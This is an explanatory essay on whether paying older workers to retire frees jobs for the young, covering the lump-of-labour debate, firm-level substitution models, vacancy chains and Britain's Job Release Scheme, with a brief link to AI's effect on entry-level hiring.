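# Does removing older workers free jobs for the young, and what does the answer mean for AI displacement?

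## The idea that jobs are a fixed number, and the policies built on it

Since the 1970s, many European governments have paid older workers to leave before the normal pension age, on the assumption that this would free jobs for the young. Others have shortened the working week or subsidised firms to keep their staff on fewer hours. These policies are all forms of labour rationing, which spreads or reallocates existing work by limiting who works or for how long.

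Politicians often argued for early retirement in family terms. In Lille in September 1981, the French prime minister, Pierre Mauroy, asked older workers to retire at 55 "in order to provide jobs for your sons and daughters". Britain's Labour government had started a Job Release Scheme in 1977 for the same reason. *Introduction and Summary* (Gruber, Milligan and Wise, 2010), the opening chapter of a twelve-country study, collects such statements but adds that in some countries, providing jobs for the young was not the original motive for early retirement. Fear of machines was another motive. *Releasing Jobs for the Young?* (Banks, Blundell and colleagues, 2010) quotes a British MP who in February 1979 wanted a lower exit age because of the "rapid development of microcomputer technology". The minister who replied thought the idea cost-effective but worried about the expense.

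When Britain debated lowering men's pension age from 65 to 60, officials assumed in their first costing that people who would otherwise be unemployed would fill 75%, rather than all, of the vacated jobs. In 1985, two researchers at the Institute for Fiscal Studies used 50% as their benchmark and stressed that the final cost depended heavily on this figure.

### Where the phrase came from

The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that when one person takes a job, another must lose one. The economist David Schloss named it in 1891, in an article on why workmen disliked piece-work (pay by the item instead of by the hour). His example, as retold in the 1898 edition of his *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, was a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine. Piece rates had led the man to double his output, and he felt guilty: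 "I am taking away the work of another man." Schloss thought that a large part of the working class shared the man's belief that there was only so much work to do, and that each man should hold back enough to leave some for the rest.

Schloss replied that holding back effort to make work for others was like giving up the steam plough for an iron one, then the iron one for a wooden one, and finally scratching the ground with one's fingers. But he did not think the workmen merely foolish, because unemployed members drained a union's funds, and men in distress might accept lower pay and so lower everyone's wages. Both worries make sense even if the amount of work is not fixed.

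He also treated the length of the working day as a separate matter, and said he favoured cutting it to about eight hours. Later economists still used his phrase to argue against shorter hours, and then against early retirement.

### The standard refutation

Banks and colleagues point out that a country's size bears no relation to its unemployment rate. If the number of jobs were fixed, countries with more people would have a larger share of them out of work. Millions of women also entered paid work without pushing out a similar number of men. This evidence shows that the number of jobs isn't literally fixed, but it doesn't explain where the extra jobs come from.

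Layard and Nickell (2003), in *Full employment is not just a dream*, explain why the number of jobs, over a run of years, follows the number of people able and willing to fill them. At any moment, the number of jobs depends on how much people want to buy. Central banks influence that spending by loosening monetary policy in a recession and tightening it once firms run short of workers and inflation threatens. A shortage of available labour therefore ends an expansion. If more people are ready to work, the expansion can go further before the central bank tightens.

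Comparisons between industrial countries are evidence against the idea that the number of jobs is fixed. From 1960 to 2000, employment in each country grew roughly in line with its labour force, although labour forces grew at very different rates. Countries where fewer people sought work did not have lower unemployment. Between the 1980s and the 1990s, the countries where participation fell most did not have the largest falls in unemployment.

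These comparisons are hard to reconcile with a fixed number of jobs. They are weaker evidence against a modest trade-off between old and young, because cause runs both ways. People move to places with jobs, and a weak economy both discourages jobseekers and raises unemployment. The mechanism also takes time, and a few years is a long time for a 22-year-old. Banks and colleagues think it very likely that labour markets need a while to adjust to a change in the age of the workforce, and that some substitution could show up in the very short term.

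### Walker's objection

Not everyone agrees that economists are justified in calling this idea a fallacy. Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, called the authenticity of the fallacy claim questionable and economists' explanations of it contradictory.

Tom Walker had set out the details in a 2000 chapter, *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*. Three economics dictionaries defined the fallacy in the same way but gave different reasons why it was wrong. One cited wages, another macroeconomic policy, and the third new wants and new industries. Critics of shorter hours kept attributing the belief vaguely to the public, offering no evidence that anyone held it, while campaigners for shorter hours had been denying for a century that they did.

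Walker has a point about the campaigners, but the charge of invention is weaker against governments. In its 1987 manifesto, the Labour Party said that extending the Job Release Scheme could take as many as 160,000 people out of unemployment. That estimate holds only if employers keep most of the vacated jobs and fill them with unemployed people.

Walker also offered a rival theory, which S. J. Chapman presented in 1909. Long hours tire people, so shortening the day reduces output by less than the lost hours suggest. Competition nonetheless keeps hours too long, because an employer who pays for shorter hours may lose the rested workers to a rival. Using estimates from the early 1960s, Walker calculated that a 10% cut in weekly hours, from 42 to 37.8, would lower output per worker by only 5.6%. Maintaining total output would then take 5.9% more full-time workers. Walker conceded that employers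 would face the extra hiring costs immediately but see the productivity gain only later.

The theory gives work-sharing (cutting each worker's hours in the hope that firms will employ more people) a basis that does not assume a fixed amount of anything. It offers little support for early retirement, because retiring a 62-year-old does not make the remaining workers less tired. The 5.9% figure also depends on total output staying the same, the assumption that other economists had by then singled out.

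### From a lump of labour to a lump of output

Richard Layard, Stephen Nickell and Richard Jackman renamed the error the "lump-of-output" fallacy in their 1991 textbook *Unemployment*. As Banks and colleagues summarise the argument, early retirement can reduce unemployment only if one assumes output is constant.

Suppose a labour force of 100 has 92 people in work and 8 looking, and the state pays two of the 92 to retire. If firms keep producing exactly as much as before, they hire two of the unemployed, and the unemployment rate falls from 8% to about 6.1% (6 out of 98).

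Now suppose that 8% was the lowest unemployment rate the economy could sustain without rising inflation, which economists call the NAIRU (non-accelerating-inflation rate of unemployment). At 6.1%, inflation picks up. If the government accepts this, it could have achieved the same fall in unemployment by stimulating demand, and kept the output of the two retired workers. If it acts to curb inflation, unemployment returns to 8% of a smaller labour force. About 90 people now have jobs, the country produces less, and the jobless are no better off. Jackman, Layard and Nickell (1996) conclude that a country that uses early retirement to shrink its labour supply must reduce employment correspondingly or accept more inflationary pressure.

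This argument is much better than the one about the size of countries because it shows which assumption has to fail. It also depends heavily on the NAIRU. A writer on the economics blog EconoSpeak (2016) went too far in dismissing it as a "chimera hybrid" of one dubious concept and one archaic claim, but the dependence matters in a deep slump. Unemployment is then far above any level that would raise inflation, weak demand holds output down, and the central bank has no reason to tighten, so it is not absurd to treat output as roughly fixed for a year or two. The textbook answer is that stimulus would be better still, but that is little help to a government that cannot borrow or does not set its own interest rates.

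### The firm, the town and the country

Much of the quarrel comes from people answering different questions.

When a 62-year-old leaves, the employer might refill the post, drop it or buy a machine instead. Even if the firm hires, the recruit might be 45 and come from a competitor. The refill rate, the share of jobs vacated by older workers that employers fill again, measures what firms do. Still, a swap between old and young is easiest to see at the level of the firm. Banks and colleagues expect some swapping among workers with similar skills if total output is held constant. In a 2000 paper, the British Cabinet Office complained that the fallacy of a fixed number of jobs is hard to dispel because it "feels true in individual cases", and in some of those cases it presumably is true.

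Whether young people in a town find work depends on what other jobs are available there. Wels and Macnicol, in *Is the 'lump of labour' a self-evident fallacy?*, contrast Merthyr Tydfil in Wales, which had roughly thirty jobseekers for every vacancy, with the City of London, which had about seven vacancies for every jobseeker. A young applicant turned away by one employer has others to try in the City, but may face a long spell without work in Merthyr.

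Gains and losses in different places can cancel out in national youth employment. Layard and Nickell describe how evaluators used to allow for this when judging wage subsidies. They asked employers how many subsidised recruits they would have hired anyway (economists call the money spent on these deadweight), and how many had taken a place from another recruit or from a competitor's workforce. After subtracting these, evaluators often concluded that only 20% of the subsidised jobs were new. But this method counts anyone who misses one job as permanently unemployed, when typically half of those people already had a job and were only trying to change it. Lawrence Katz of Harvard instead studied an American subsidy that stopped covering 23- and 24-year-olds after 1988, and found that 40 to 52% of the subsidised jobs were net additions. Comparing one American programme with a range of employer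 surveys proves little by itself, but the flaw in the survey method is clear without that comparison.

A firm that keeps its older staff can hire fewer young people without changing national youth employment. A scheme can also record a new hire for every departure without raising the national total, if the firms would have hired anyway. Economists call it crowding out when some workers are not hired, or lose hours, pay or promotions, because others stay in work. The extent of crowding out depends on wages, demand and how similar the two groups are.

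Another weakness of national figures is that booms raise employment at every age and slumps lower it, so employment among older and younger workers tends to rise and fall together even if they compete for jobs.

### What counts as a job gained

Studies of this question use several measures of success, and these do not always move together.

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
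| Employment rate | People in work, divided by everyone in the age group | Falls when more people study; an hour's work a week counts as a job |
| Unemployment rate | Jobseekers, divided by jobseekers plus people in work | Can rise although no more people are looking for work |
| Unemployed share of the age group | Jobseekers, divided by everyone in the age group | Leaves out people who have given up looking |
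| Hiring | New recruits in a given period | Recruits may simply have moved from another firm |
| Job quality | Pay, hours, type of contract, promotion | Counts of jobs miss it entirely |

If 50 of a hundred people in their early twenties work, 10 are looking for work and 40 study, their unemployment rate is 16.7% and the unemployed share of the group is 10%. If ten of the workers then go back to college, the employment rate drops from 50% to 40% and the unemployment rate rises to 20%, even though the number of people looking for work hasn't changed.

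Governments can lower the official unemployment count without creating jobs. From 1981 Britain let men over 60 who had been out of work for a year claim a higher benefit if they stopped registering as unemployed, and in 1983 it extended the offer to all men over 60. The official count fell, but the policy opened no vacancies for young people.

Wels and Macnicol object to using rates at all, because rates hide changes in the size of each generation, and prefer to count people. In British data for 1992 to 2016, they found that when more people over 65 worked, more 18- to 24-year-olds were outside both work and education. This is only a weak reason to doubt the consensus, because the link appears within the same quarter but disappears one and two quarters later, and it is reversed for workers aged 50 to 64.

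They also calculate that full-time-equivalent jobs in Britain grew by 29% between 1951 and 2018 while the population grew by 30%, and conclude that there is a lump of labour after all. But the number of jobs was not fixed, since it grew by more than six million. The standard refutation predicts roughly this pattern, with jobs growing in step with the population.

### Three kinds of policy

Under early-exit schemes, the state pays people to stop working before the normal pension age. Work-sharing laws permanently cut hours instead of removing workers. Short-time work, best known by its German name Kurzarbeit, cuts hours temporarily, and a public subsidy replaces part of the lost pay.

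The permanent measures can work only if firms want the same amount of work done every year, or if productivity rises in the way Chapman described. Short-time work needs only a temporary fall in demand and jobs that will be worth having again afterwards. Jackman and colleagues rejected rationing as a cure for lasting unemployment, but they accepted that flexible hours and participation can reduce unemployment's swings over the business cycle without changing its average.

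AI has revived the old question because beginners' jobs look especially exposed to it. *The most reassuring argument about AI and jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a seller of legal software who invoked the lump-of-labour fallacy to reassure lawyers while entry-level hiring was doing badly. AI also makes the argument against a fixed number of jobs less secure, because that argument assumes employers meet extra demand by hiring people.

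## What happens after an older worker leaves

An early-exit scheme only vacates a job. Its effect on young people depends on what the employer does with that job, who gets it, and how the state pays for the pension. If the retiree was already unemployed, no job opens up, but other job seekers have one fewer competitor.

### From the empty post to the new recruit

The employer can refill the post, drop it, buy a machine, divide the work among the remaining staff or, now, hand it to AI software. A firm that wants to shrink will often abolish the post, because it is easier to let a worker retire than to dismiss one. Britain's Redundancy Payments Act of 1965 made employers compensate workers who lost their jobs, so that overstaffed industries could cut staff with less resistance. In practice, companies used it to get rid of older workers, according to Banks and colleagues.

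Firms that are not shrinking usually replace workers who leave. *Vacancy Chains* (Elsby, Michaels and colleagues, 2022) found that American workplaces often report the same headcount for years while people keep quitting. *Jobs and Matches* (Schoefer and Mercan, 2019) explains this by the one-off cost of creating a job. For example, a firm that has already paid for an office will want someone in it. In German employer surveys from 2000 to 2015, 56% of vacancies were for posts that someone had left, and about 35% were for new permanent posts. At larger west German workplaces, each additional quit was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires.

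Most people who quit are not retiring, however, and a firm's quits and hires can both respond to the same good or bad news. Unexpected deaths avoid the second problem. Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, compared about 34,000 small German firms where a worker had died unexpectedly with similar firms where none had. The firms that lost a worker hired 0.40 more people in the first year, 0.23 more in the second and 0.08 more in the third, or about 0.7 in total. Their headcount was back to normal by the third year. They needed less than one recruit per death partly because some of the workers who died would have left anyway, and partly because the remaining staff stayed longer, on slightly higher pay. The recruits were also older and more experienced than the people these firms usually hired, so beginners were less likely to get these jobs. Unlike with these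 deaths, employers can see a retirement coming and train a successor or plan to do without one.

*Retirements, Vacancy Chains, and the Secular Decline in Worker Reallocation* (Murray, 2019) estimated a much higher figure for the United States, 2.1 hires in the year after a retirement. A firm that loses one person is unlikely to need two permanent replacements, so the estimate probably includes hires who soon left and were themselves replaced. Before a statistical correction, the relationship between retirements and hiring in Murray's data was close to zero, which is another reason to treat the estimate with caution.

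When an older worker retires, the job that opens to outsiders may not be the one the retiree held. In *Crowded Career Ladders?*, Badalyan (2026) describes theories of "slot constraints", in which a firm has a fixed number of positions at each level. When a supervisor retires, a colleague moves up, someone else takes the colleague's place, and the firm advertises a job near the bottom. Badalyan cites earlier research in which insiders filled 44 to 88% of positions, with the highest share at the top of the hierarchy. A school-leaver can therefore benefit when a 62-year-old leaves, even without being able to do that person's job.

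If the firm hires someone unemployed from outside, the number of unemployed people falls by one. If it hires a student or a parent at home, employment rises but that number stays the same. The recruit may also come from another job, which then becomes vacant. Economists call the resulting series of vacancies a vacancy chain. It ends when an employer hires someone without a job or leaves a post empty.

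In Murray's data, the lowest-paying fifth of employers hired 33% of their recruits from other firms, and the highest-paying fifth hired 53%. A retirement from a low-paying firm led to about 1.6 moves between employers, and one from a high-paying firm led to about 3.4. These numbers of moves depend on the doubtful estimate of 2.1 hires per retirement, but the difference between low-paying and high-paying employers is plausible. When someone retires from a well-paid job, a jobless young person may well get work several moves later, at another firm and on lower pay.

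### Counting the net jobs

The steps combine into a formula:

**Net youth jobs = exits × refill rate × share of the resulting hires that are young and jobless − youth jobs lost through higher taxes and wages**

A pension frees no extra job if the person was about to retire anyway, so only additional exits count. Any estimate of the share of freed jobs that go to young workers also has to cover the whole chain of hires, because the first recruit may come from another firm and leave a job open there.

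Here is an example with invented numbers. A scheme persuades 1,000 people to retire who would otherwise have kept working. Employers refill 80% of vacated posts. Half of all recruits come from another job and half are jobless, and 30% of the jobless recruits are under 25. The retirements first lead to 800 hires, 400 of them jobless people and 400 from other employers. Refilling the posts those 400 leave creates 320 more hires, 160 of them jobless people, and the process continues in smaller rounds. By the end, about 667 jobless people have found work. About 200 of them are under 25, which is equal to 25% of the 800 posts refilled at the start.

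Now suppose that higher taxes and wages eventually cost 150 other young people a job:

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.25 − 150 = 50

The scheme has added a net 50 youth jobs. If the retirees' employers had refilled only half of the posts, the gain before losses would have been 125 instead of 200, and the net result would have been a loss of 25 youth jobs. An evaluator who looked only at the retirees' direct replacements would have counted 120 young people instead of 200. Before counting the effects of taxes and wages, 1,000 people have stopped working and 667 have started, so total employment is down by 333 even though more young people have jobs.

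The 75% and 50% figures in British cost estimates from the 1980s combined the share of vacated jobs that were filled again with the share that went to unemployed people. They counted unemployed people of any age, so the figures for young people alone would have been lower.

### What the firm does at a given wage

The formula treats the refill rate as given, but that rate depends on how useful young workers are to a firm with fewer older ones. *Closing the Retirement Door and the Lump of Labor* (Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, 2017) models this for a pension reform that forces firms to keep older workers. An early-exit scheme does the opposite, so the signs of the predicted effects reverse.

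Let the firm's output be L^α, where L is its total labour input and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each addition to L adds less output than the one before, as more people share the same machines and premises. L combines younger workers, Y, and older workers, O:

L = [aY^ρ + (1 − a)O^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here a is the weight of younger workers, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If young workers' pay rises by 1% relative to older workers' pay, a firm free to choose its mix cuts its ratio of young to old workers by σ%. A high σ means the two groups can easily do each other's work.

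The firm hires younger workers until the last one adds just as much output as he or she costs. One more young worker adds a(L/Y)^(1/σ) to the labour input, and each unit of labour input adds αL^(α − 1) to output. At a wage w, the firm therefore stops hiring when

w = αL^(α − 1) × a(L/Y)^(1/σ)

Suppose that extra older workers raise L by 1% while Y stays the same. The output from another unit of labour then falls by about (1 − α)%, because the workplace is more crowded. This is the scale effect. At the same time, a young worker adds about (1/σ)% more to L, because there are more experienced people to work with. This is the complementarity effect. If the wage cannot move, the firm employs fewer young people when the scale effect is larger, which means when 1 − α > 1/σ, or

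σ > 1/(1 − α)

With α = 0.7, the threshold is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Young and old workers are substitutes in this firm above that threshold and complements below it.

The size of the effect also depends on s, the share of L that older workers supply. The labour input changes by s times the percentage change in O plus (1 − s) times the percentage change in Y. Putting this into the hiring condition and holding w fixed gives

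% change in Y ÷ % change in O = s[1 − σ(1 − α)] ÷ [s + (1 − s)σ(1 − α)]

The table shows the results for α = 0.7 and s = 0.3. The last column is for a firm with 30 older and 70 younger workers, all equally productive.

| σ | Effect of 10% more older workers on employment of younger ones | Effect of three more older workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4.1% | 2.9 more younger workers |
| 2 | +1.7% | 1.2 more |
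| 3.3 | none | no change |
| 5 | −1.1% | 0.8 fewer |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | −4.3% | 3 fewer |

The bottom row is the only case in which each older worker displaces a younger one, and it is the case early-retirement campaigners had in mind. *A clash of generations?*, by Boeri, Garibaldi and Moen, shows that this requires both that older and younger workers be perfect substitutes and that the wage be fixed. At σ = 5, which is already a high degree of substitution, three retirements would open less than one job for a younger worker, and at σ = 2 they would eliminate one younger worker's job.

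*The effect of early retirement schemes on youth employment*, by René Böheim and Thomas Nice in IZA World of Labor, cites research in which workers with similar skills were imperfect substitutes even when only five years apart in age. That is enough to reject the bottom row for a 62-year-old and a 22-year-old, but it does not show whether σ is nearer 2 or 5, so the model alone cannot determine the sign. The model also groups together everyone who is not old, though a 50-year-old is presumably a closer substitute for a 62-year-old than a beginner is.

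The argument also assumes that the firm cannot freely change the number of its other older workers. If it could, a firm forced to keep some would let others go, and a firm that lost some to early retirement would hire others of the same age. Either way, demand for young workers would not change. The argument further assumes that wages are fixed. If pay is flexible and everyone who wants to work keeps looking, wages adjust until firms again employ everyone available. Retirements then affect young people's pay rather than how many of them work. Fixed pay is a reasonable assumption over a year or two, particularly in a slump, when employers rarely cut wages, but not over a decade.

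### Paying for the pension

An early retiree stops paying contributions and starts drawing a pension. In the earlier example, two of the 92 workers in a labour force of 100 retire early. If each pension is half the average wage, the two together cost one average wage, or about 1.1% of everyone's pay. The government saves as much in benefits as it spends on the pensions if the jobs go to two people who had been drawing benefits of the same size, but it saves nothing if firms abolish the posts.

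When the government funds early retirees' pensions through payroll taxes, hiring becomes more expensive unless workers accept lower take-home pay. The tax also falls on employers who never had an early retiree, and it lasts as long as the pensions do. Counts of refilled posts leave out the young people who aren't hired because of the tax.

Early retirement also affects spending, because a household that goes from a wage to a pension usually spends less. If a jobless person takes the job, that person's household spends more, and the two changes may roughly cancel. If nobody does, shops and other firms lose sales. An IZA World of Labor article says there is no clear explanation yet for why youth employment tends to rise when older people work more, but it names the spending of employed older people and the lighter tax burden as the most likely reasons.

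### Why unemployment returns to its old rate

Layard, Nickell and Jackman conclude that early retirement lowers employment and in the long run leaves the unemployment rate unchanged. This conclusion depends on a claim about how people bargain over pay, which *How Can Unemployment be Reduced?* sets out.

Workers ask for more when unemployment is low, because an employer can't easily replace them and they can find another job. What firms can afford to pay depends on productivity and competition. Write n for the logarithm of employment and l for the logarithm of the labour force, so that n − l falls when the unemployment rate rises. Wage demands are then

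w = c + b(n − l)

where b measures how strongly they respond and c stands for everything else, such as unemployment benefits and union power. If firms can afford a wage w*, demands are affordable only when n − l = (w* − c)/b. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on how many people there are. If early retirement cuts the labour force by 2%, employment has to fall by 2% as well. Should firms try to keep employment up by hiring the unemployed, wage demands rise above what they can pay, and they stop hiring.

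The argument depends on wages responding as strongly to the size of the labour force as to employment. The chapter reports that they do, citing statistical studies of wages over time in which the two effects were about equal in size and opposite in sign. If the labour force affected wages only half as much as employment does, a 2% cut in the labour force would reduce employment by 1%, and unemployment would fall.

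The chapter adds that early retirement had spread most in the countries where unemployment had risen most, while Japan had seen neither. This is weak evidence, because governments introduced early retirement in response to unemployment. The chapter nonetheless concludes that early retirement is "an excellent way of making a country poorer".

The economist Robert Hall once raised a related objection to vacancy chains. As long as the unemployment rate is steady, he argued, each move from unemployment into work needs a matching move the other way, so a chain does not simply end when a jobless person gets a job. Schoefer and Mercan reply that the number of openings can rise for a time. Whether it does depends on how much employers cut back on creating new jobs when they have to compete for recruits. Schoefer and Mercan reviewed 15 studies and found little sign of such cutbacks in the short run.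 For example, when a government temporarily subsidised hiring by some employers, those that didn't qualify did not hire less.

A temporary gain in jobs might also have a lasting benefit if it keeps some young people out of long-term unemployment. According to *How Can Unemployment be Reduced?*, people who have been out of work for over a year find jobs much less easily and do much less to hold wages down. But the chapter favors helping the long-term unemployed directly, which doesn't require anyone else to stop working.

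### The short run and the long run

Capital also takes time to adjust. The scale effect exists only because the firm's buildings and equipment are fixed. With a smaller workforce, firms eventually replace fewer machines and rent less space, until each worker has about as much equipment as before. In the model, output is then proportional to labour, so α is in effect 1 and the threshold 1/(1 − α) becomes infinite. Only complementarity is left, so having fewer older workers reduces demand for the young. For the same reason, CESifo (2004), a European research network, draws long-run labour demand as a horizontal line. Once firms can adjust their capital, the wage they can pay no longer depends on how many people work.

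The table shows what each channel predicts when older workers leave early.

| Channel | First year or two | After wages and capital adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Refilled posts | More hiring, some of it of jobless young people | The gain fades as the unemployment rate returns to its old level |
| Scale effect | More demand for the young | None |
| Complementarity effect | Less demand for the young | Less demand for the young, or lower pay |
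| Payroll taxes | Little effect if the government borrows or saves on benefits | Fewer jobs at all ages, or lower take-home pay |
| Wage pressure | Weak in a slump, strong in a boom | Employment falls in line with the labour force |
| Spending | Lower if posts stay empty | Lower, because fewer people earn and produce |

Most of the factors that favour the young are in the middle column, and a slump strengthens some of them. Fewer people quit their jobs in a slump, so fewer posts become vacant. Schoefer and Mercan calculate that American job openings would have fallen by 20% instead of 30% in the recession after 2007 if replacement hiring had held steady. A retirement is then one of the few events that open a post, and a jobless applicant is less likely to lose it to someone moving from another firm. But firms in a slump also have too little work for their existing staff, so many will not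 replace an older worker who leaves.

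## Schemes that paid older workers to leave

To keep employers from leaving retirees' posts empty, a government can add a replacement condition to its early-exit scheme. An employer may then use the scheme only if it hires someone, usually an unemployed person, for the vacated job. Britain, France and Belgium put this condition in their schemes, and West Germany made a subsidy conditional on hiring a replacement. Mirkin (1987), a United Nations economist, found that governments trying to shrink the labour supply used early retirement more often than any other method, including sending guest workers home and keeping children in school longer.

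### Britain's Job Release Scheme

The minister who announced the scheme in August 1976 admitted having doubts about whether it could be practical and cost-effective. It opened on 3 January 1977 as a six-month trial but continued to accept new applicants for eleven years.

Men of 64 and women of 59, who were within a year of the state pension, could stop work and draw £23 a week tax-free until the pension began. Those who did could not take another job or start a business. At first the offer covered only the assisted areas, which received special government aid and had just over half of the country's unemployed.

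John Golding, the junior minister in charge of the bill, told MPs that in return an employer had to recruit a full-time worker from the unemployment register as soon as possible (Hansard, 1977). The recruit did not have to take the departing worker's job, because a colleague might have first claim to be promoted into it. The recruit did not have to be young either, although Golding hoped that younger people would benefit most.

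Unemployed people close to pension age could also claim the allowance if they gave up looking for work. By mid-February 1977, officials had approved 4,775 applications from the unemployed and 1,737 from people with jobs, so nearly three quarters of the allowances had opened no vacancy. From July the government accepted only full-time workers.

Because the allowance was paid at a flat rate, it suited the low-paid of those eligible, and people who could also draw a company pension. Banks and colleagues calculate that it was 40% above the basic state pension and 70% above unemployment benefit, but it was low compared with average earnings. In the 1977 debate, the Conservative MP David Madel cited the shipbuilder Swan Hunter, where about 200 of 14,000 employees qualified and two had applied. The scheme's appeal to low-paid workers may have helped the unemployed a little, since a low-paid vacancy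 is more likely to go straight to someone without a job.

Ministers kept changing the eligible age. The table shows how many applications were approved under each set of rules, according to Hansard (1982), and monthly averages calculated from those figures.

| Period | Who could join | Approved | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 1977 | Men of 64 and women of 59 in assisted areas, with or without a job | 16,786 | 2,800 |
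| July 1977 to March 1978 | Same ages and areas, full-time workers only | 7,722 | 860 |
| April 1978 to April 1979 | Same ages, all of Great Britain | 27,514 | 2,100 |
| May 1979 to early April 1980 | Men from 62, disabled men from 60, women of 59 | 66,293 | 6,000 |
| April 1980 to October 1981 | Men of 64 again; disabled men and women as before | 39,120 | 2,100 |
| November 1981 to January 1982 | Men from 63 | 13,284 | 4,400 |
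| February to May 1982 | Men from 62 | 20,339 | 5,100 |
| **Total** | | **191,058** | |

Applications almost tripled when men could join at 62, partly because men of 62, 63 and 64 could all apply at once. The annual figures in Hansard (1988) add up to about 318,500 entrants by the end of 1987, at a gross cost of roughly £1.5 billion before adjusting for inflation.

That does not mean the scheme created 318,500 extra jobs. A man who left at 64 would normally have retired at 65 anyway, so the scheme brought his vacancy forward by at most a year, or three years if he left at 62. Madel had pointed out that many managers might simply be replacing someone earlier than usual. The state had to pay a new group of leavers every year to keep the same number of jobs open.

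### The microcomputer argument

This was awkward for anyone who saw the scheme as an answer to automation. Ronald Atkins, the Labour MP who raised microcomputers in the Commons in February 1979, wanted workers to be able to join at 60. He argued that even a phased reduction in the age would provide "many thousands of jobs for younger people" (Hansard, 1979). John Grant, the employment minister who answered, promised only to consider the age further. Another MP, David Stoddart, then proposed lowering the retirement age for everyone, as the quickest way to cut unemployment. Grant replied that the cost would be high.

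Atkins soon got part of what he wanted. In a written answer of 8 March (Hansard, 1979), the employment secretary, Albert Booth, said the government had decided to let men join from 62, and disabled men from 60. Employers would still have to hire from the register. In the exchange with Atkins, nobody estimated how many jobs computers would eliminate or asked how bringing retirements forward by a few years would help if the jobs were gone for good.

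### What each job cost

A year's allowance came to £1,196. Ministers put the net cost at about £560, according to Hansard (1976), because the state would save about £636 in unemployment benefit and other spending. If the employer recruited nobody, or recruited someone who would soon have found work anyway, the state would lose those savings and pay the full £1,196.

Let *r* be the share of departures that take one person off unemployment who would otherwise have stayed on it. Suppose, too, that the official £560 assumed a full saving for every departure. Then

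net cost per person taken off unemployment = (1,196 − 636*r*) ÷ *r*

| Replacement assumption | Net cost per leaver | Net cost per person taken off unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £560 | £560 |
| 88% | £636 | £723 |
| 75% | £719 | £959 |
| 50% | £878 | £1,756 |

Lowering *r* from the government's 75% to the 50% that the Institute for Fiscal Studies used raises the cost by 83%, because a lower *r* both reduces the savings and spreads the bill over fewer jobs. Both percentages come from estimates for a lower male pension age, which would not have required employers to replace the workers who left, so they may be too low for a scheme that does.

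The 88% was the government's own estimate for the Job Release Scheme (Hansard 1987). Officials thought that every 100 people on the scheme lowered the unemployment count by 88. Their estimate for the Young Workers Scheme, which subsidised employers of low-paid young people, was only 28 per 100. They said they had tried to allow for people who would have found work anyway, but 88% still looks high, for reasons that appear in the evaluation below.

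Ministers liked the scheme mainly because it was cheaper than a general cut in the pension age. In a written answer in Hansard, Golding expected 70,000 men aged 62 to 64 to join the expanded scheme in a year, at a gross cost of £115 million. Lowering the male pension age to 62 would have affected 730,000 men and cost £1,330 million. The cost per man was similar, at about £1,640 for the scheme and £1,820 for the general cut. But the general cut would also have paid men who had already stopped working and so had no jobs to vacate.

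Even for the cheaper option, annual spending rose from £21.7 million in 1978–79 to a peak of £280 million in 1984–85. Hansard (1985) gives the net cost that year as about £1,650 per person, after deducting only social security savings.

### Who left and who was hired

Banks and colleagues treated each change in the eligible age as an experiment. In 1979, for example, men of 62 became eligible but men of 61 did not, so a larger fall in employment among the 62-year-olds could be due to the scheme. Across all the changes, they estimate that eligibility lowered the employment rate of men aged 62 to 64 by 3.6 percentage points, from a base of 44%.

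The estimate assumes that the two groups would have fared alike without the scheme, but they may not have. Employment fell when the government opened the scheme to younger men, but did not measurably recover when the government shut them out again. Banks and colleagues suspect that more older workers might have left as unemployment rose, even without an allowance.

If the estimate is right, many of the people the scheme paid would have left work anyway. A fall of 3.6 points among 730,000 men is about 26,000 men. At the 1984–85 allowance rates of £48 to £70.55 a week, £280 million was enough to support between 76,000 and 112,000 people. The comparison is crude because some recipients were women and the estimate covers several years. But even if the scheme supported only 76,000 people and a third of them were women, about half of the men would have stopped working anyway.

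Banks and colleagues could not detect any gain for the young. They had no comparison group, because any unemployed young person might have filled a released job, so they could only compare years when the scheme was large with years when it was small. Youth unemployment was higher when the scheme was large, but they do not blame the scheme, because governments had expanded it in response to rising youth unemployment and cut it back in 1985, just as the rise stopped.

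Even a modest success would have been hard to detect. If 80% of the 26,000 additional exits were refilled and 25% of those jobs went to the young and jobless, as in the earlier worked example, they would have gained 5,200 jobs. In a country with about four million people aged 20 to 24, that is a change of about 0.1 percentage points, too small to distinguish from the swings of a recession. The failure to find a gain is therefore good evidence against politicians' expectation that the scheme would visibly reduce youth unemployment, but poor evidence that no young person got a job through it.

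Better records might have settled more. Banks and colleagues had no data on the individual leavers and recruits, so they had to use a general labour force survey. The department had not followed up the leavers. In 1995 a minister told Parliament that since early retirement had been the objective, nobody had considered what happened to people once their allowance ended (Hansard, 1995).

### Replacement conditions on the Continent

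Schemes in other countries, including France and Belgium, paid more and were open to workers at younger ages. *Labor Force Participation by the Elderly and Employment of the Young* (Ben Salem, Blanchet and colleagues, 2010) describes the French schemes, and *The Effects of Early Retirement on Youth Unemployment* (Jousten, Lefèbvre and colleagues, 2010) describes the Belgian ones.

| Scheme | Who could leave | Income | What the employer owed |
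|---|---|---|---|
| France: solidarity contracts, 1982–83 | Workers from 55 who resigned, with over ten years of contributions | 70% of gross pay | Replace each leaver and keep total staff constant |
| France: ARPE, 1995–2000 | Workers from 58 with 40 years of contributions | 65% of gross pay | Hire a replacement, preferably under 26, or refund the unemployment insurance fund |
| Belgium: conventional prepension, from 1973 | Workers whom the employer laid off at 60, later at 58 or younger | Unemployment benefit plus half the gap between it and net pay | Hire someone on full-time unemployment benefit, and pay the top-up |
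| Belgium: legal prepension, 1976–82 | Men from 60 and women from 55, by choice | The same, with the state paying the top-up | Hire an unemployed person under 30 |

The French solidarity contracts had the tightest rule. Under the British condition, a firm that recruited dozens of people a year could name one of them as the replacement without changing its hiring. A French firm also had to maintain its headcount for at least a year, so it could not count a planned hire and then let another post lapse. But the rule attracted the employers whose behaviour it was least likely to change, because a firm that already intended to keep its staff constant could sign without altering its plans, while a firm that needed to shrink had a strong reason not to sign.

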